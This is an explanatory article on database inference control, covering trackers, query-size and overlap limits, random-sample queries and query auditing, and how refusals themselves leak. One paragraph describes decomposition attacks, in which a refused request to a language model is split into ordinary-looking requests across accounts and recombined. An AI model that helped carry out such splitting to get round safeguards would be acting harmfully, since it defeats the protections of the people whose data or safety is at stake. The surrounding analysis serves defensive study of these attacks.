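# Database inference control and forbidden requests split across sessions

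## How permitted answers add up to a forbidden one

Inference control is the part of database security that deals with what people can deduce from answers a system permits. It mainly concerns statistical databases, which answer questions about groups with counts, sums or averages but must keep individual records secret. Census data are the classic case, and hospital and payroll records raise the same problem. According to Anderson's textbook chapter *Inference Control*, compilers of economic data were already masking the figures of single firms in the 1920s. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer (1983) say that computer scientists' interest in databases that answer questions on demand began with a 1970 article by Hoffman and Miller.

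Suppose an employer can ask the company's health insurer for statistics about employees. Someone logs in and asks how many employees who joined the company before 1 March have a certain illness. The answer is 417. Someone using a second account asks the same question about employees who joined before 2 March, and the answer is 418. Only one person joined on 1 March, and everyone in the office knows who it was, so anyone who sees both answers can work out that this person has the illness.

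The two counts come from *Reconstruction Attacks* (Wu, 2021), where one person asks both questions. Splitting the questions between two accounts doesn't change the arithmetic, but it matters a great deal for the defence. Wu first describes a simpler attack, in which the employer asks how many employees have a given birthday, live in a given postcode and have the illness. If the insurer answers 1, it has exposed somebody. It could prevent this by replacing every small count with "less than 5", but that rule wouldn't hide 417 and 418, which are both large.

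### Query sets and compromise

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) sets out a model that fits the example. Each record has some fields used to select people, such as sex, department or start date, and others that hold confidential values. A query combines a condition with a statistic, such as the number of people who joined before 1 March and have the illness, or the sum of salaries for professors in the mathematics department. The records that satisfy the condition form the query set. In the insurer's case, the second query set contains everybody in the first and at most one more person, so subtraction isolates that person.

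Deducing protected information from individually permitted answers in this way is called an inference attack. It works with sums as well as counts. Denning and Schlorer imagine an engineering department with one female professor. Anyone who has the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can subtract the second from the first to get her salary.

A compromise occurs when someone deduces from the answers a confidential fact they did not know before. Denning and colleagues call it positive if the asker learns a value in a person's record, and negative if the asker learns only that the record does not contain a particular value. If the insurer's second answer had also been 417, the newcomer would not have the illness, and the compromise would be negative. The distinction makes little difference for a field with two possible values, since ruling out one establishes the other.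 It matters more for amounts of money, because someone who learns that a donor did not give $200 has ruled out only one of many possible amounts.

The attack on the newcomer also required knowing, from outside the database, who joined on 1 March and that nobody else did. The asker can check the second fact by repeating the two questions without the illness and seeing whether the counts differ by one. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, call such facts supplementary knowledge and consider assumptions about it crucial to any defence, because the same counts can reveal more to some askers than to others. If two people had joined that day, a difference of zero or two would still reveal whether each was ill. A difference of one would leave an outsider unsure which of them was ill, but each of the two knows their own health and would learn the other's.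 Denning and Schlorer note that a database may have to treat statistics about groups of two as sensitive for this reason.

### Judging one request and judging a set of answers

Most computer security relies on access control, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as the process of "granting or denying specific requests". The employer in the example broke no access control rule, because it asked only for counts, which it was entitled to do.

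Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, explain why the operating system's method of access control does not carry over to statistical databases. An operating system can break a complex operation into accesses to single files and decide on each one independently, because whether a user may read one file does not depend on what they read earlier. In a statistical database, the harm a new answer can do depends on the answers the user already has. Inference control, meaning any rule or mechanism intended to prevent inference attacks, therefore has to evaluate a set of answers together.

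Their own example shows how far such a set can be from looking dangerous. Nine contributors gave money to political parties. The database reports only totals for contributors who share an attribute: their industry, their party, their region, or how much favour the administration showed them. That makes twelve possible totals, and each covers three contributors. Yet the totals reveal that the first contributor, a Democrat from the steel industry in the Northeast who enjoyed high favour, gave $60,000. One combination that yields the figure uses eight of the twelve totals:

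| Permitted total | Amount ($) | Multiplied by | Result ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 270,000 | 1 | 270,000 |
| Democrats | 186,000 | 1 | 186,000 |
| High favour | 510,000 | 4 | 2,040,000 |
| Northeast | 90,000 | 3 | 270,000 |
| Low favour | 174,000 | 2 | 348,000 |
| Sugar | 120,000 | −4 | −480,000 |
| South | 510,000 | −3 | −1,530,000 |
| Republicans | 564,000 | −1 | −564,000 |
| Sum | | | 540,000 |

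The multipliers make everyone else's contributions cancel out. A Democrat from the sugar industry in the Northeast, for instance, has a weight of 1 + 3 − 4 = 0. The first contributor has a weight of 1 + 1 + 4 + 3 = 9, so dividing the $540,000 sum by 9 gives that person's contribution, $60,000. Withholding one of the twelve totals would not prevent this, because the three totals in each category (industry, party, region and favour) add up to $930,000, and anyone can recover the missing one by subtraction.

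### Sessions, accounts and collusion

If the danger lies in the combination of answers, a defence has to know which answers to consider together. Computer systems already group activity by session and by account. NIST defines a session as a persistent interaction that begins when a user proves who they are to the system and ends when the connection terminates. An account is the registration by which a service recognises a returning user, and it can span any number of sessions. Neither necessarily corresponds to one person, because someone can register twice and several people can share a login. Two or more people can also collude, which means pooling their answers to learn what none of them could learn from their own answers alone.

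Suppose the insurer keeps a log for each account and checks every new question against that account's log. If the attacker asks the two questions about the illness from different accounts, one log holds the count 417 and the other holds 418. A single count of about four hundred people doesn't expose anyone, so both logs pass. The second log is also identical to that of an honest researcher who wanted only the figure for 2 March, so no check confined to that log can refuse the attacker without also refusing the researcher. A log that restarts with each session is weaker still, because the attacker can defeat it from a single account by logging out between the two questions.

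Adam and Wortmann objected in 1989 that rules limiting how far one user's queries may overlap are ineffective when several users cooperate. Anderson adds that an operator can hardly ever be sure that one user has not registered under two names. Even if every user is honest and distinct, someone may later take over one of the accounts.

Permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one without anyone conspiring. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) describes two professors with authorised access to the same student database. In March, one publishes that 202 of the 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000. In April, the other, unaware of this, publishes that the figure is 201 out of 3,004. A student who reads both articles concludes that a classmate from one of these families has left, asks around, and learns his name. She never queried the database,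 and neither professor could have prevented the disclosure alone, because neither knew what the other had released or would release.

Someone can use a language model in the same way, by splitting a task the service would refuse into requests that ordinary users also make, then combining the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Because the party collecting the answers may use many accounts, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that party from the set of requests a service can link to one another.

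### Refusing, blurring and keeping a record

Designers can refuse some queries, make the answers less exact, or keep a record of what the database has released. They often combine these three defences, each of which depends on different information.

The simplest form of refusal is a minimum size for the query set. To apply it, the system needs to know only how many records a query covers and how many the database holds. It needs the total because a very large query set is as risky as a very small one. Anyone who can ask about everybody, and then about everybody except one person, can subtract the second answer from the first to learn about that person. So a database of *N* records with a minimum of *k* must refuse sets smaller than *k* and also sets larger than *N* − *k*. Even then, the rule is weak. The count of 417 passes any minimum an insurer would plausibly set, and a user can add irrelevant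 records to a forbidden small set until it passes, then subtract their contribution from the answer (a trick known as a tracker).

A stricter way to refuse queries is to fix in advance the complete list of statistics that anyone may have, as census agencies do when they publish tables with some cells left blank. The designers then have to know which figures people will want and how each published figure depends on the others. This is feasible for a census with known tables but much harder for a database whose records change daily and whose users think up their own questions.

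Blurring, which the technical literature calls perturbation, alters either the stored data or the answers. It allows a database to answer more questions, but how well it protects secrets depends on the method. Suppose the insurer rounds every count to the nearest multiple of five. Then 417 becomes 415 and 418 becomes 420. Only one person joined between the two dates, so the change in the rounded count shows that this person had the illness. If the counts had been 415 and 416, both would have been rounded to 415, and that pair of questions would not have revealed the secret.

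Adding random noise to the answers avoids this particular failure. In the second version of Nissim and colleagues' story, the professors get noisy counts of 204 and 199 instead of 202 and 201, and the reader can no longer tell that a student from a rich family has left. To choose the amount of noise, the designer needs to know how much one person's record can change an answer, which is one for a count, and how many answers the database will give, because averaging repeated answers reduces the noise. If each answer has fresh noise with a standard deviation of 5, averaging 400 answers to each of the insurer's two questions reduces the error in their difference to about 0.35, well below the gap of one that exposes the newcomer.

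The system could stop the averaging by giving the same blurred answer each time a question recurs, provided it can recognise the question when it is reworded. Denning and Schlorer point out that there is no efficient way to recognise rewordings for arbitrary conditions. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, gives a mathematical basis for choosing the noise, and NIST reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it.

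A record of released answers protects nobody by itself, but the other two methods can use it. The system can refuse a query because of what earlier answers already disclosed, which is the idea of query auditing, or it can stop answering when past answers have weakened the protection from noise too much. Denning and Schlorer credit the first proposal of this kind to Fellegi, who published it in 1972 without a practical way to carry it out. The record has to contain every relevant answer, including those since published in articles. To use it well, the operator also has to know what users have learned elsewhere and which of them can pool their answers.

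An operator who cannot find out which askers pool their answers can still treat them all as one party. This prevents the disclosure in the opening example. Once the insurer has released the count for 1 March, a shared record of answers shows that the count for 2 March would isolate one person, so the system refuses to release it. But the system refuses whoever asks second, even a researcher who has never heard of the first asker and wants the figure only for the purpose stated in the application.

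## Trackers and limits on the size and overlap of queries

A limit on the size of the query set is the cheapest of these defences, because the system can check each query without remembering any other. Denning and colleagues examined it with an invented table of twelve people at a university's College of Mathematical Sciences (CS stands for computer science):

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($K) | Political contribution ($) |
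|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | CS | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Math | Professor | 15 | 100 |
| Cook | F | Math | Professor | 25 | 200 |
| Dodd | F | CS | Professor | 15 | 50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 | 0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 | 150 |
| Grady | M | CS | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
| Hayes | M | Math | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Irons | F | CS | Student | 3 | 10 |
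| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
| Knapp | F | Math | Professor | 25 | 100 |
| Lord | M | CS | Student | 3 | 0 |

Someone who knows that Dodd is a female CS professor wants to find out her salary. If the system answers every query, they can learn it from two counts, the number of female CS professors and the number of female CS professors who earn $15K, because both are one. A system that refuses queries matching fewer than two records blocks both counts.

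The asker can then find Dodd's salary by subtraction. All twelve people together earn $194K, and everyone except the female CS professors earns a total of $179K, so Dodd earns $15K. The query that returns $179K covers eleven records, so only the upper limit of *N* − *k* can block it. With *N* = 12 and a minimum of *k* = 2, the system answers only queries that cover between 2 and 10 records.

Read strictly, this rule also bars the total for all twelve people. In *Inference Controls* (1982), a chapter of her textbook on data security, Denning notes that a system may as well release that figure. Anyone can work it out by adding the men's total to the women's.

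### The individual tracker

In 1975 Schlorer showed how to get around both limits by using what the asker already knows about the target. The asker splits the description "female CS professor" into "female" and "CS professor", then requests two permitted totals. The five women earn $90K in total, and the four women who are not CS professors earn $75K in total. Dodd's salary is therefore $90K − $75K = $15K. The corresponding counts, 5 − 4 = 1, confirm that nobody else fits her description.

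Denning and colleagues call the condition "female but not a CS professor" an individual tracker, and the four women who meet it are the padding. If the padded sets are still too small, the asker can add the same group of unrelated people to both queries, and that group also cancels out.

Schlorer's original version used only counts, so the asker had to guess the salary. To test $25K, the asker counts the women who either are not CS professors or earn $25K. The answer is still four, so Dodd does not earn $25K. The same count with $15K gives five, so she earns $15K. Using sums, as Palme did, makes guessing unnecessary.

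The attack needs a description that fits only one person. If the asker knows only that Dodd is a woman in the CS department, the description also fits Irons, and the counts show that one of them earns $15K but not which. The asker also has to build a new tracker for each target.

### The general tracker

Denning and colleagues removed that last restriction. Their general tracker is a single condition *T* that unlocks every refused query in the database. Any condition will do if the number of records it covers satisfies

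2*k* ≤ COUNT(*T*) ≤ *N* − 2*k*.

In the university table this means between 4 and 8 records. Seven of the twelve people are men, so "male" qualifies. The asker finds Dodd's salary as follows:

1. The men earn $104K and the women $90K, so everyone together earns $194K.
2. The people who are male or a female CS professor earn $119K. This set contains the seven men and Dodd.
3. The people who are female or a female CS professor earn $90K. This set contains just the five women, because Dodd is already among them.
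4. Dodd's salary is $119K + $90K − $194K = $15K.

The sets in steps 2 and 3 together cover everyone in the college once, except Dodd, whom they cover twice. Subtracting the total for everyone leaves one copy of her salary. For any refused small set *C* and any sum or count *q*, the same reasoning gives

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone).

The system will always answer these padded queries. Suppose *C* has fewer than *k* records and *T* has between 2*k* and *N* − 2*k*. The set "*C* or *T*" contains all of *T*, so it has at least 2*k* records, which is above the minimum. It also has fewer than *k* + (*N* − 2*k*) = *N* − *k* records, which is below the maximum. The set "not *T*" also has between 2*k* and *N* − 2*k* records, so the same argument applies to "*C* or not *T*".

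When a set is too large, the asker applies the method to the few people left out. For example, the system refuses to total the contributions of the eleven people who are male or professors, a set that leaves out only Irons. Padding her record with the men gives $695, padding it with the women gives $510, and the total for everyone is $1,195. The refused total is therefore 2 × $1,195 − $695 − $510 = $1,185.

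Once the asker has the total for everyone, they can compute a refused statistic for each further small set with two queries. They can do this without knowing anything about anyone in the database, but they need a description of a named person to link the statistic to that person.

### How common trackers are

A general tracker cannot exist if *k* is more than a quarter of *N*, because the permitted range for *T* is then empty. Otherwise, Denning and colleagues proved that one always exists if the askable conditions can sort the records into at least 2*k* + 1 distinct classes. If we take 2*k* + 1 classes and pick 4*k* records, with at least one from each class, then by a lemma about whole numbers some of the classes together hold exactly 2*k* of the chosen records. Those classes can also hold at most *N* − 4*k* unchosen records, so they cover between 2*k* and *N* − 2*k* records in total, as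 a general tracker must.

With *k* = 2 this takes five classes, and the university table has ten different combinations of sex, department and position. A database with fewer classes may have no tracker. If *k* = 2 and eight records fall into classes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, a tracker would have to cover exactly four records, and no combination of classes does. Real records are usually much more varied, which makes a database useful for research but also makes it likely to contain a tracker. In a medical database that Schlorer studied, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records.

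Finding a tracker is also easy. Schlorer calculated that if all the values in each category are equally likely, more than 99% of the possible query sets will often be trackers, so a guess will usually succeed. Denning and colleagues acknowledged in 1979 that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. By 1982 Denning had described a systematic search. The asker starts with one set that is too small and one that is too large, then pads the small one and trims the large one until either falls in the range required for a tracker. The number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of distinguishable groups. In an experiment on a medical database, one or two queries were often enough.

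### Stricter size limits

Raising *k* above *N*/4 rules out general trackers but not other attacks, and at *N*/4 the system already refuses about half of all possible query set sizes. In the university table with *k* = 4, the system answers only queries that cover between 4 and 8 people. Denning and colleagues got round this limit with a double tracker, a pair of conditions in which everyone who meets the first also meets the second. The four mathematicians are all among the eight professors, and both groups are within the limits. The professors gave $1,150 to political causes, the mathematicians $900, and the mathematicians and Dodd together $950. The formula for Dodd's contribution is $1,150 + $950 − $900 − $1,150 = $50. The two professor totals cancel because Dodd is not a mathematician. They would differ if the target were one.

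Double trackers can work for *k* up to *N*/3. For larger *k*, Schlorer found union trackers, which are two or more separate groups of permitted size. At least one of these groups leaves out the target, so the asker queries that group with the target added, then subtracts the group's own total. Union trackers can exist even when *k* is close to *N*/2, where the system answers only questions about groups of roughly half the population. Denning concluded that controls based on size alone are "doomed to failure".

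In 1980, Friedman and Hoffman proposed a more careful version of the size limit that also checks what each query would reveal by subtraction. Suppose *k* = 2 and someone asks for the total salary of the women outside the statistics department. Flynn is the only woman in that department, so subtracting the answer from the total for all women would give her salary, and the system refuses. Denning found two weaknesses. A query that uses *m* characteristics has 2<sup>*m*</sup> such sets to check, or 1,024 for ten characteristics. The check also misses attacks that subtract several groups from a larger one. In the university table, the women in CS earn $18K and the women in mathematics earn $50K, and neither query implies a group smaller than two. Subtracting both from the women's $90K gives Flynn's salary, $22K.

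Restricting the form of the questions does not solve the problem either. *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy* (Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia, 2003) studies business systems that total figures over ranges, such as sales for adjoining months and regions. Users of such a system cannot combine arbitrary conditions with "or" and "not", which the classic trackers need, but they can still use ranges as padding. The edges of a forbidden rectangle, extended across a two-dimensional table, cut the table into nine blocks. If the minimum query set is no more than a ninth of all the records, at least one of the other eight blocks is large enough to query. When that block touches the forbidden rectangle at a corner, four permitted queries give the forbidden figure. The asker requests the total for the smallest rectangle that contains both, subtracts the totals for the two strips that start with the permitted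 block and run along that rectangle's sides, and adds back the permitted block's total because it was subtracted twice.

### Limits on overlap

Trackers work by subtracting nearly identical sets. The five women and the four women who are not CS professors have four records in common. A system could therefore refuse any query that shares more than *r* records with an earlier one. Dobkin and colleagues worked out how much protection this gives when every query is a sum over exactly *k* records and the asker already knows *l* of the values. They proved that an asker needs at least

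1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1)) / *r*

queries to discover a new value. The proof counts what has to cancel. To isolate one unknown value, the asker must eliminate every other unknown value, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The opening query brings in *k* records. At most *l* + 1 of them, the known values and the target, do not have to appear again. Each later query can repeat at most *r* of the rest, so covering them all a second time takes at least (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r* further queries.

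If each query covers 100 people and no two queries may share more than one person, someone with no prior knowledge needs at least 100 queries to work out one person's value. If two queries may share up to ten people, the minimum falls to 11. Adam and Wortmann judged that, for typical settings, the minimum is too low to be a practical hindrance.

Dobkin and colleagues also showed how to carry out such an attack by solving linear equations. Take *k* = 3 and *r* = 1, and suppose that the asker can name any three people and get their total salary. Six of Dodd's colleagues go into a grid:

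| | | | Row total ($K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Baker | Cook | 60 |
| Engel | Flynn | Hayes | 58 |
| **Column total with Dodd added ($K):** 53 | 52 | 58 | |

The asker requests the two row totals, then the total for each of the three columns with Dodd added. No two of these five queries share more than one person. The column queries add up to $163K and include each colleague once and Dodd three times. Subtracting the sum of the row totals, $118K, leaves $45K, which is three times Dodd's salary of $15K.

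In general, the grid has *k* − 1 rows of *k* people, and the attack takes 2*k* − 1 queries. For groups of 100, that means 199 queries and a database of at least 9,901 records. With fewer than 5,050 records, no such attack can work, because the asker would run out of new people to include in permitted queries. When *r* is larger, the asker can fill the grid with blocks of people instead of individuals. With groups of 100 and overlaps of up to ten, someone who already knows nine values needs at most 19 queries.

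Knowing whom each query covers is harder in practice than in the example. Users of a statistical database normally select people by their characteristics, so they would need to know a description of each person in the grid that fits no one else. Adam and Wortmann thought users would rarely know that much, and Denning thought a database might be safe from the attack if people had to carry it out by hand. Other statistics, such as medians, can be easier to attack. A limit of one shared record allows queries on two groups that have exactly one person in common. If no two people in the groups have the same grade and both groups have a median grade of 3.4, the shared person's grade must be 3.4.

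If the system limits the overlap between queries and stops answering before the number of queries reaches the lower bound, nobody can solve for a new value from the sums. That number has to include the queries of everyone who might pool answers, because checking each account separately fails here as it did for the insurer.

Applying the limit to all users together closes that gap but allows very few queries. Once anybody has received the total salary for the whole college, every later query overlaps it completely. Even a single honest user could not get both a total for everyone and separate totals for men and women. Denning and Schlorer concluded that overlap control is of no practical interest because it withholds so much. It is also slow, since the system has to compare each new query set with every earlier one.

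### Answering from random samples

All these attacks depend on the asker controlling exactly which records a query covers. *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (Denning, 1980) proposed taking that control away. The US Census Bureau had released a random sample of one record in 1,000 from its 1960 census, but a sample that small would be useless in a small database. For each query, Denning's system draws a new sample that includes most of the matching records and computes the answer from it.

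To choose the sample, the system gives every record a random-looking string of bits, turns the wording of each query into a pattern that fixes a few of those bits, and leaves out the records that match. If the pattern fixes four bits, each record has a 1 in 16 chance of being left out, so the sampling probability *p* is 15/16, or 0.9375. The same wording always produces the same sample, so repeating a query word for word reveals nothing new. A slightly different query produces a quite different sample.

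That difference makes the subtraction fail. Suppose the sample for "women" omits Cook, and the sample for "women who are not CS professors" omits Irons. The sampled salaries total $65K and $72K. Subtracting the second total from the first gives −$7K, from which the asker learns nothing about Dodd.

Honest users pay for this with some accuracy. If a query set has *n* records, the number kept varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). After the system scales the count back up, the typical relative error (the root-mean-square error) is

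√((1 − *p*) / (*np*)).

For *p* = 0.9375, the predicted error is 2.6% for a set of 100 records and 1% for a set of 667. For *p* = 0.5, it is 10% for 100 records and 33% for nine records. Denning checked the formula with 300 random queries on simulated databases. In a database of 1,000 records with *p* = 0.9375, the measured error for sets of 500 to 600 records was 1.1%, as predicted. Averages of evenly spread values had errors about 40% smaller than counts.

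The same small errors make a tracker's estimates useless. A count of 500 people with *p* = 0.9375 is typically off by about six, and the attacker is looking for a difference of one. Denning ran 50 tracker attacks on each of three databases. The average error in the target's estimated count was 222% for the database of 100 records, 448% for 500 and 759% for 1,000. Estimates of the target's value in a numerical field were off by 442% to 589%.

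Queries still need a minimum query-set size, because a high *p* will usually keep every record in a very small set. Denning analysed one model of query sizes in which a reported count of one is correct about 90% of the time when *p* is above 0.9.

The protection wears down if the asker can put the same question in different words. "Male and aged at least 50" covers the same people as "neither female nor under 50", but the system draws a new sample for it. The asker can also add a condition that nobody meets, such as "or a pregnant man". Averaging *m* such answers divides the error by √*m*. To pin down a count to an interval one record wide with 95% confidence, the asker needs roughly

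*m* = 15 × *n* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

answers. For a set of 100 records this is about 1,500 rewordings with *p* = 0.5 but only about 100 with *p* = 0.9375, so the setting that serves honest users best is also the easier one to attack. Salaries take more work. In a database of 20,000 people, an attacker who uses half of them as padding and wants a typical value to within 10% needs over 85,300 estimates with *p* = 0.9375, or 1.28 million with *p* = 0.5. Denning considered this enough to defeat someone typing queries by hand, but recognised that a computer might generate them automatically.

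Denning's remedy was to derive the pattern from the matching records, so that any two queries covering the same people would get the same sample. This defeats rewording but requires a second pass through the data. It does not stop someone who splits the women into those under 40 and those aged 40 or over, adds the two answers, and then repeats the process with a different dividing age. Each split gives a new estimate of the same total. To catch this, Denning suggested monitoring the queries for systematic patterns, which requires keeping a record of them.

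## Query auditing and what a refusal gives away

A record of past queries can reveal suspicious patterns. If the answers are exact sums, a system can also use the record to calculate what they imply together, and refuse a new query only when its answer would complete a compromise. Users then get exact figures, and no query is refused merely because it covers few records or overlaps with an earlier one. Query auditing originally meant reading the logs by hand. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, described a program to do the auditing, which became known as Audit Expert.

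### Sums as rows of zeros and ones

Audit Expert writes each answered query as a row of numbers with one entry per record. The entry is 1 if the query covers the record and 0 if it does not. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, illustrate the method with four students whose scores are confidential:

| Student | Gender | Address | Department | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
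| 1 | F | New York | Computer science | 82 |
| 2 | M | Washington | Mechanical engineering | 75 |
| 3 | M | Washington | Computer science | 71 |
| 4 | F | New York | Computer science | 83 |

Someone asks for the total score of the students from New York. This query has the row (1, 0, 0, 1), and the auditor releases the answer, 165. The same person then asks for the total score of the computer science students, which has the row (1, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the first row from the second leaves (0, 0, 1, 0), which covers only student 3. The auditor refuses the second query because the asker could subtract the totals in the same way, 236 − 165 = 71, and learn student 3's score.

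Besides subtracting one answer from another, askers can multiply answers by any numbers before adding them, as in the example of the nine political contributors. The auditor therefore refuses a query if any combination of the rows, including the new one, would leave only one record with a non-zero entry.

Suppose the second question had been about all four students, with the row (1, 1, 1, 1). No combination of this row with (1, 0, 0, 1) isolates a single student, so the auditor would release the total, 311. It would then also release the total for the two men, because anyone could already calculate it as 311 − 165 = 146.

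The auditor can check the infinitely many possible combinations without trying each one. It stores the rows in the reduced form used to solve simultaneous equations, in which each row has a 1 in some column where all the other rows have a 0. Any combination of two or more stored rows then has at least two non-zero entries, because no other row can cancel the entry in a row's own column. So if any combination isolates a record, one of the stored rows already does, and the auditor only has to look for a row with a single non-zero entry.

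To reduce a new row, the auditor compares it with up to *n* stored rows of *n* entries each, where *n* is the number of records. The work per query therefore grows with *n*², from about a million steps for 1,000 records to about a trillion for a million records. The auditor never stores more than *n* rows, because a query that follows from earlier ones adds no row and at most *n* rows can be independent of one another. Chin and Ozsoyoglu intended the method for small databases, and Adam and Wortmann agreed that it suits only small ones.

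The auditor also catches combinations that a limit on overlap misses, such as the five queries that placed Dodd's colleagues in a grid. Audit Expert would answer the first four and refuse the fifth.

Each of the two women can still work out the other's score by subtracting her own from the New York total, a risk with any group of two. The operator can prevent this by entering the asker's own score as a separate row, but must first find out who is asking and what they know.

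The order of the questions also affects who gets an answer. If someone had asked for the computer science total first, the auditor would have released it and refused the New York total. An operator might prefer to choose the queries that give users the most information without a compromise. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that this choice is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

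Shieh and Lin show that adding and deleting records creates further problems for auditing. Suppose the auditor has released the total for students 1, 2 and 3, and student 1 then leaves. If the operator deletes that student's column, the stored row for that query now covers only students 2 and 3. A request for their current total then looks like a repeat of an old query, so the auditor answers it, and the difference between the two totals is student 1's score.

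Deleting a column can also cause false alarms. Deleting student 1's column, for example, would reduce a released total for students 1 and 2 to a row for student 2 alone, although nobody could work out student 2's score. If the operator never deletes a column, the log grows without limit, which is why Chin restricted the method to databases that do not change. Shieh and Lin proposed deleting a column only when every column connected to it through shared queries also belongs to someone who has left.

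### Bounded values and yes/no data

Auditing can take place offline or online. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe an offline auditor as one that checks whether a finished list of queries and answers revealed anything forbidden, so it detects a compromise after the fact. An online auditor receives queries one at a time and must decide on each before releasing the answer. For exact sums of unbounded numbers, Audit Expert's test works for both kinds of auditing. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* recommends using it in a static mode, which reduces time and storage enough to make it feasible for large databases.

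Audit Expert treats any number, positive or negative, as a possible value, but real data have limits that an asker can exploit. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, gives an example in which the combined sales of models A and C are 200, and those of models A and B are 4,200. Audit Expert would release both totals because they don't reveal any model's exact sales. But sales cannot be negative, so model A sold at most 200 and model B sold between 4,000 and 4,200, a range narrower than 5% of model B's actual sales.

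To catch such cases, an auditor has to calculate the smallest and largest values each record could have, given the answers and the limits. For real numbers, this means solving two linear programming problems per record, a standard kind of optimisation for which efficient methods exist. Li and colleagues put the total work for *m* queries on the order of *mn*<sup>5.5</sup>, compared with *mn*<sup>2</sup> for Audit Expert. For a database of 100 records, that is a difference of a factor of ten million, ignoring constant factors.

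Counts over yes/no data, such as whether someone has an illness, are harder still. Shmatikov gives an example with four people whose values *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* are each 1 for yes or 0 for no. An asker has received three counts:

*w* + *x* + *y* = 1
*y* + *z* = 1
*x* + *z* = 1

If the values could be any real numbers, these equations would have infinitely many solutions and would determine none of the four, so Audit Expert would detect no disclosure. If every value must be 0 or 1, there is only one solution. The last two equations make *x* and *y* equal. They cannot both be 1, because *w* would then have to be −1. So both are 0, and *w* and *z* are 1.

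Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000) proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* that even the offline version of this problem is computationally hard. A short argument for this, adapted from Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, starts from an NP-complete puzzle. Given a list of trios drawn from a group of people, the task is to choose some of the people so that every trio contains exactly one chosen person.

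The puzzle becomes a database if we add one more person, Sam, who has an illness that nobody else has. For each trio, someone asks how many people among the trio and Sam are ill. Every answer is 1. The answers would be the same if Sam were healthy and each trio had exactly one ill member, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. The answers therefore prove Sam's illness exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An auditor that could always determine quickly whether the answers prove Sam's illness could also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

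This result is for the worst case, and some restricted kinds of query are easier to audit. If every query covers a range on a single scale, such as everyone aged 30 to 39, an auditor can solve the problem exactly and efficiently. Li and colleagues explain that the extreme solutions of the linear programs are then always whole numbers, so the method for real values also gives the right result for whole ones.

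For unrestricted queries, Kleinberg and colleagues offered a test that refuses some harmless queries along with the risky ones. Suppose every ill person has a healthy counterpart who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two people's values would not change any answer, so the answers cannot reveal which of them is ill. The auditor can quickly check whether everyone would still have a counterpart after a new query, and refuse if not. But because the auditor uses the true values to decide, a refusal can itself reveal something about them.

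### How a refusal leaks

Suppose an auditor refuses a count over yes/no data exactly when the true answer would compromise someone. Asked how many of two colleagues are ill, it answers if the count is 1, because either could be the ill one, and refuses if the count is 0 or 2. The asker can therefore infer from a refusal that the two are alike. By pairing one person with each of the others in turn, the asker can sort the whole staff into two groups, one ill and one healthy. Learning one person's status from another source is then enough to identify which group is which.

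*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013), the journal version of a 2005 conference paper, identified the leaking of information through refusals as a general flaw in online auditing. A method that works offline can fail online because an offline auditor has no refusals to account for. Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, adds that an attacker could use some of the auditors proposed earlier to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

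With maximum queries, a refusal can reveal an exact figure. Suppose an auditor has released the largest of five confidential values:

max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>5</sub>) = 10.

The asker then requests max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>4</sub>). If this is also 10, the auditor can release it, because the asker still won't know which of the four values is 10. If it is lower, the answer would show that *x*<sub>5</sub> is 10, so the auditor refuses. But the asker can work out that the auditor refuses only when the maximum of the four is lower than 10, so a refusal also shows that *x*<sub>5</sub> is 10.

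An asker can repeat this across a database by dividing the people into groups of three. For each group, they request the maximum of all three values, then the maximum of each pair. If there is no tie for the highest value, the auditor answers for the two pairs that include the person who has it and refuses the other pair. With four questions per group, the asker learns the exact values of a third of the people in the database.

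Combining different statistics, such as sums and maximums, creates more ways for a refusal to reveal data. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, three values add up to 15 and the auditor refuses to release their maximum, which must be at least 5. A maximum above 5 would be safe to release because several combinations of values would fit it, but a maximum of exactly 5 would mean that all three values are 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three values.

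A refusal can also leave the asker with two possibilities that a later answer narrows to one. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor counts narrowing a value to a range one unit wide as a compromise. It refuses to release *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>. Only a sum of at most 1 or at least 199 would narrow the values that far, so both values must lie between 0 and 1 or between 99 and 100. The asker next requests *d*<sub>2</sub> + *d*<sub>3</sub>, and the auditor releases the answer, 50, which is harmless by itself. But this answer rules out a value of 99 or more for *d*<sub>2</sub>, so *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> lie between 0 and 1, and *d*<sub>3</sub> lies between 49 and 50.

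### Simulatable auditors

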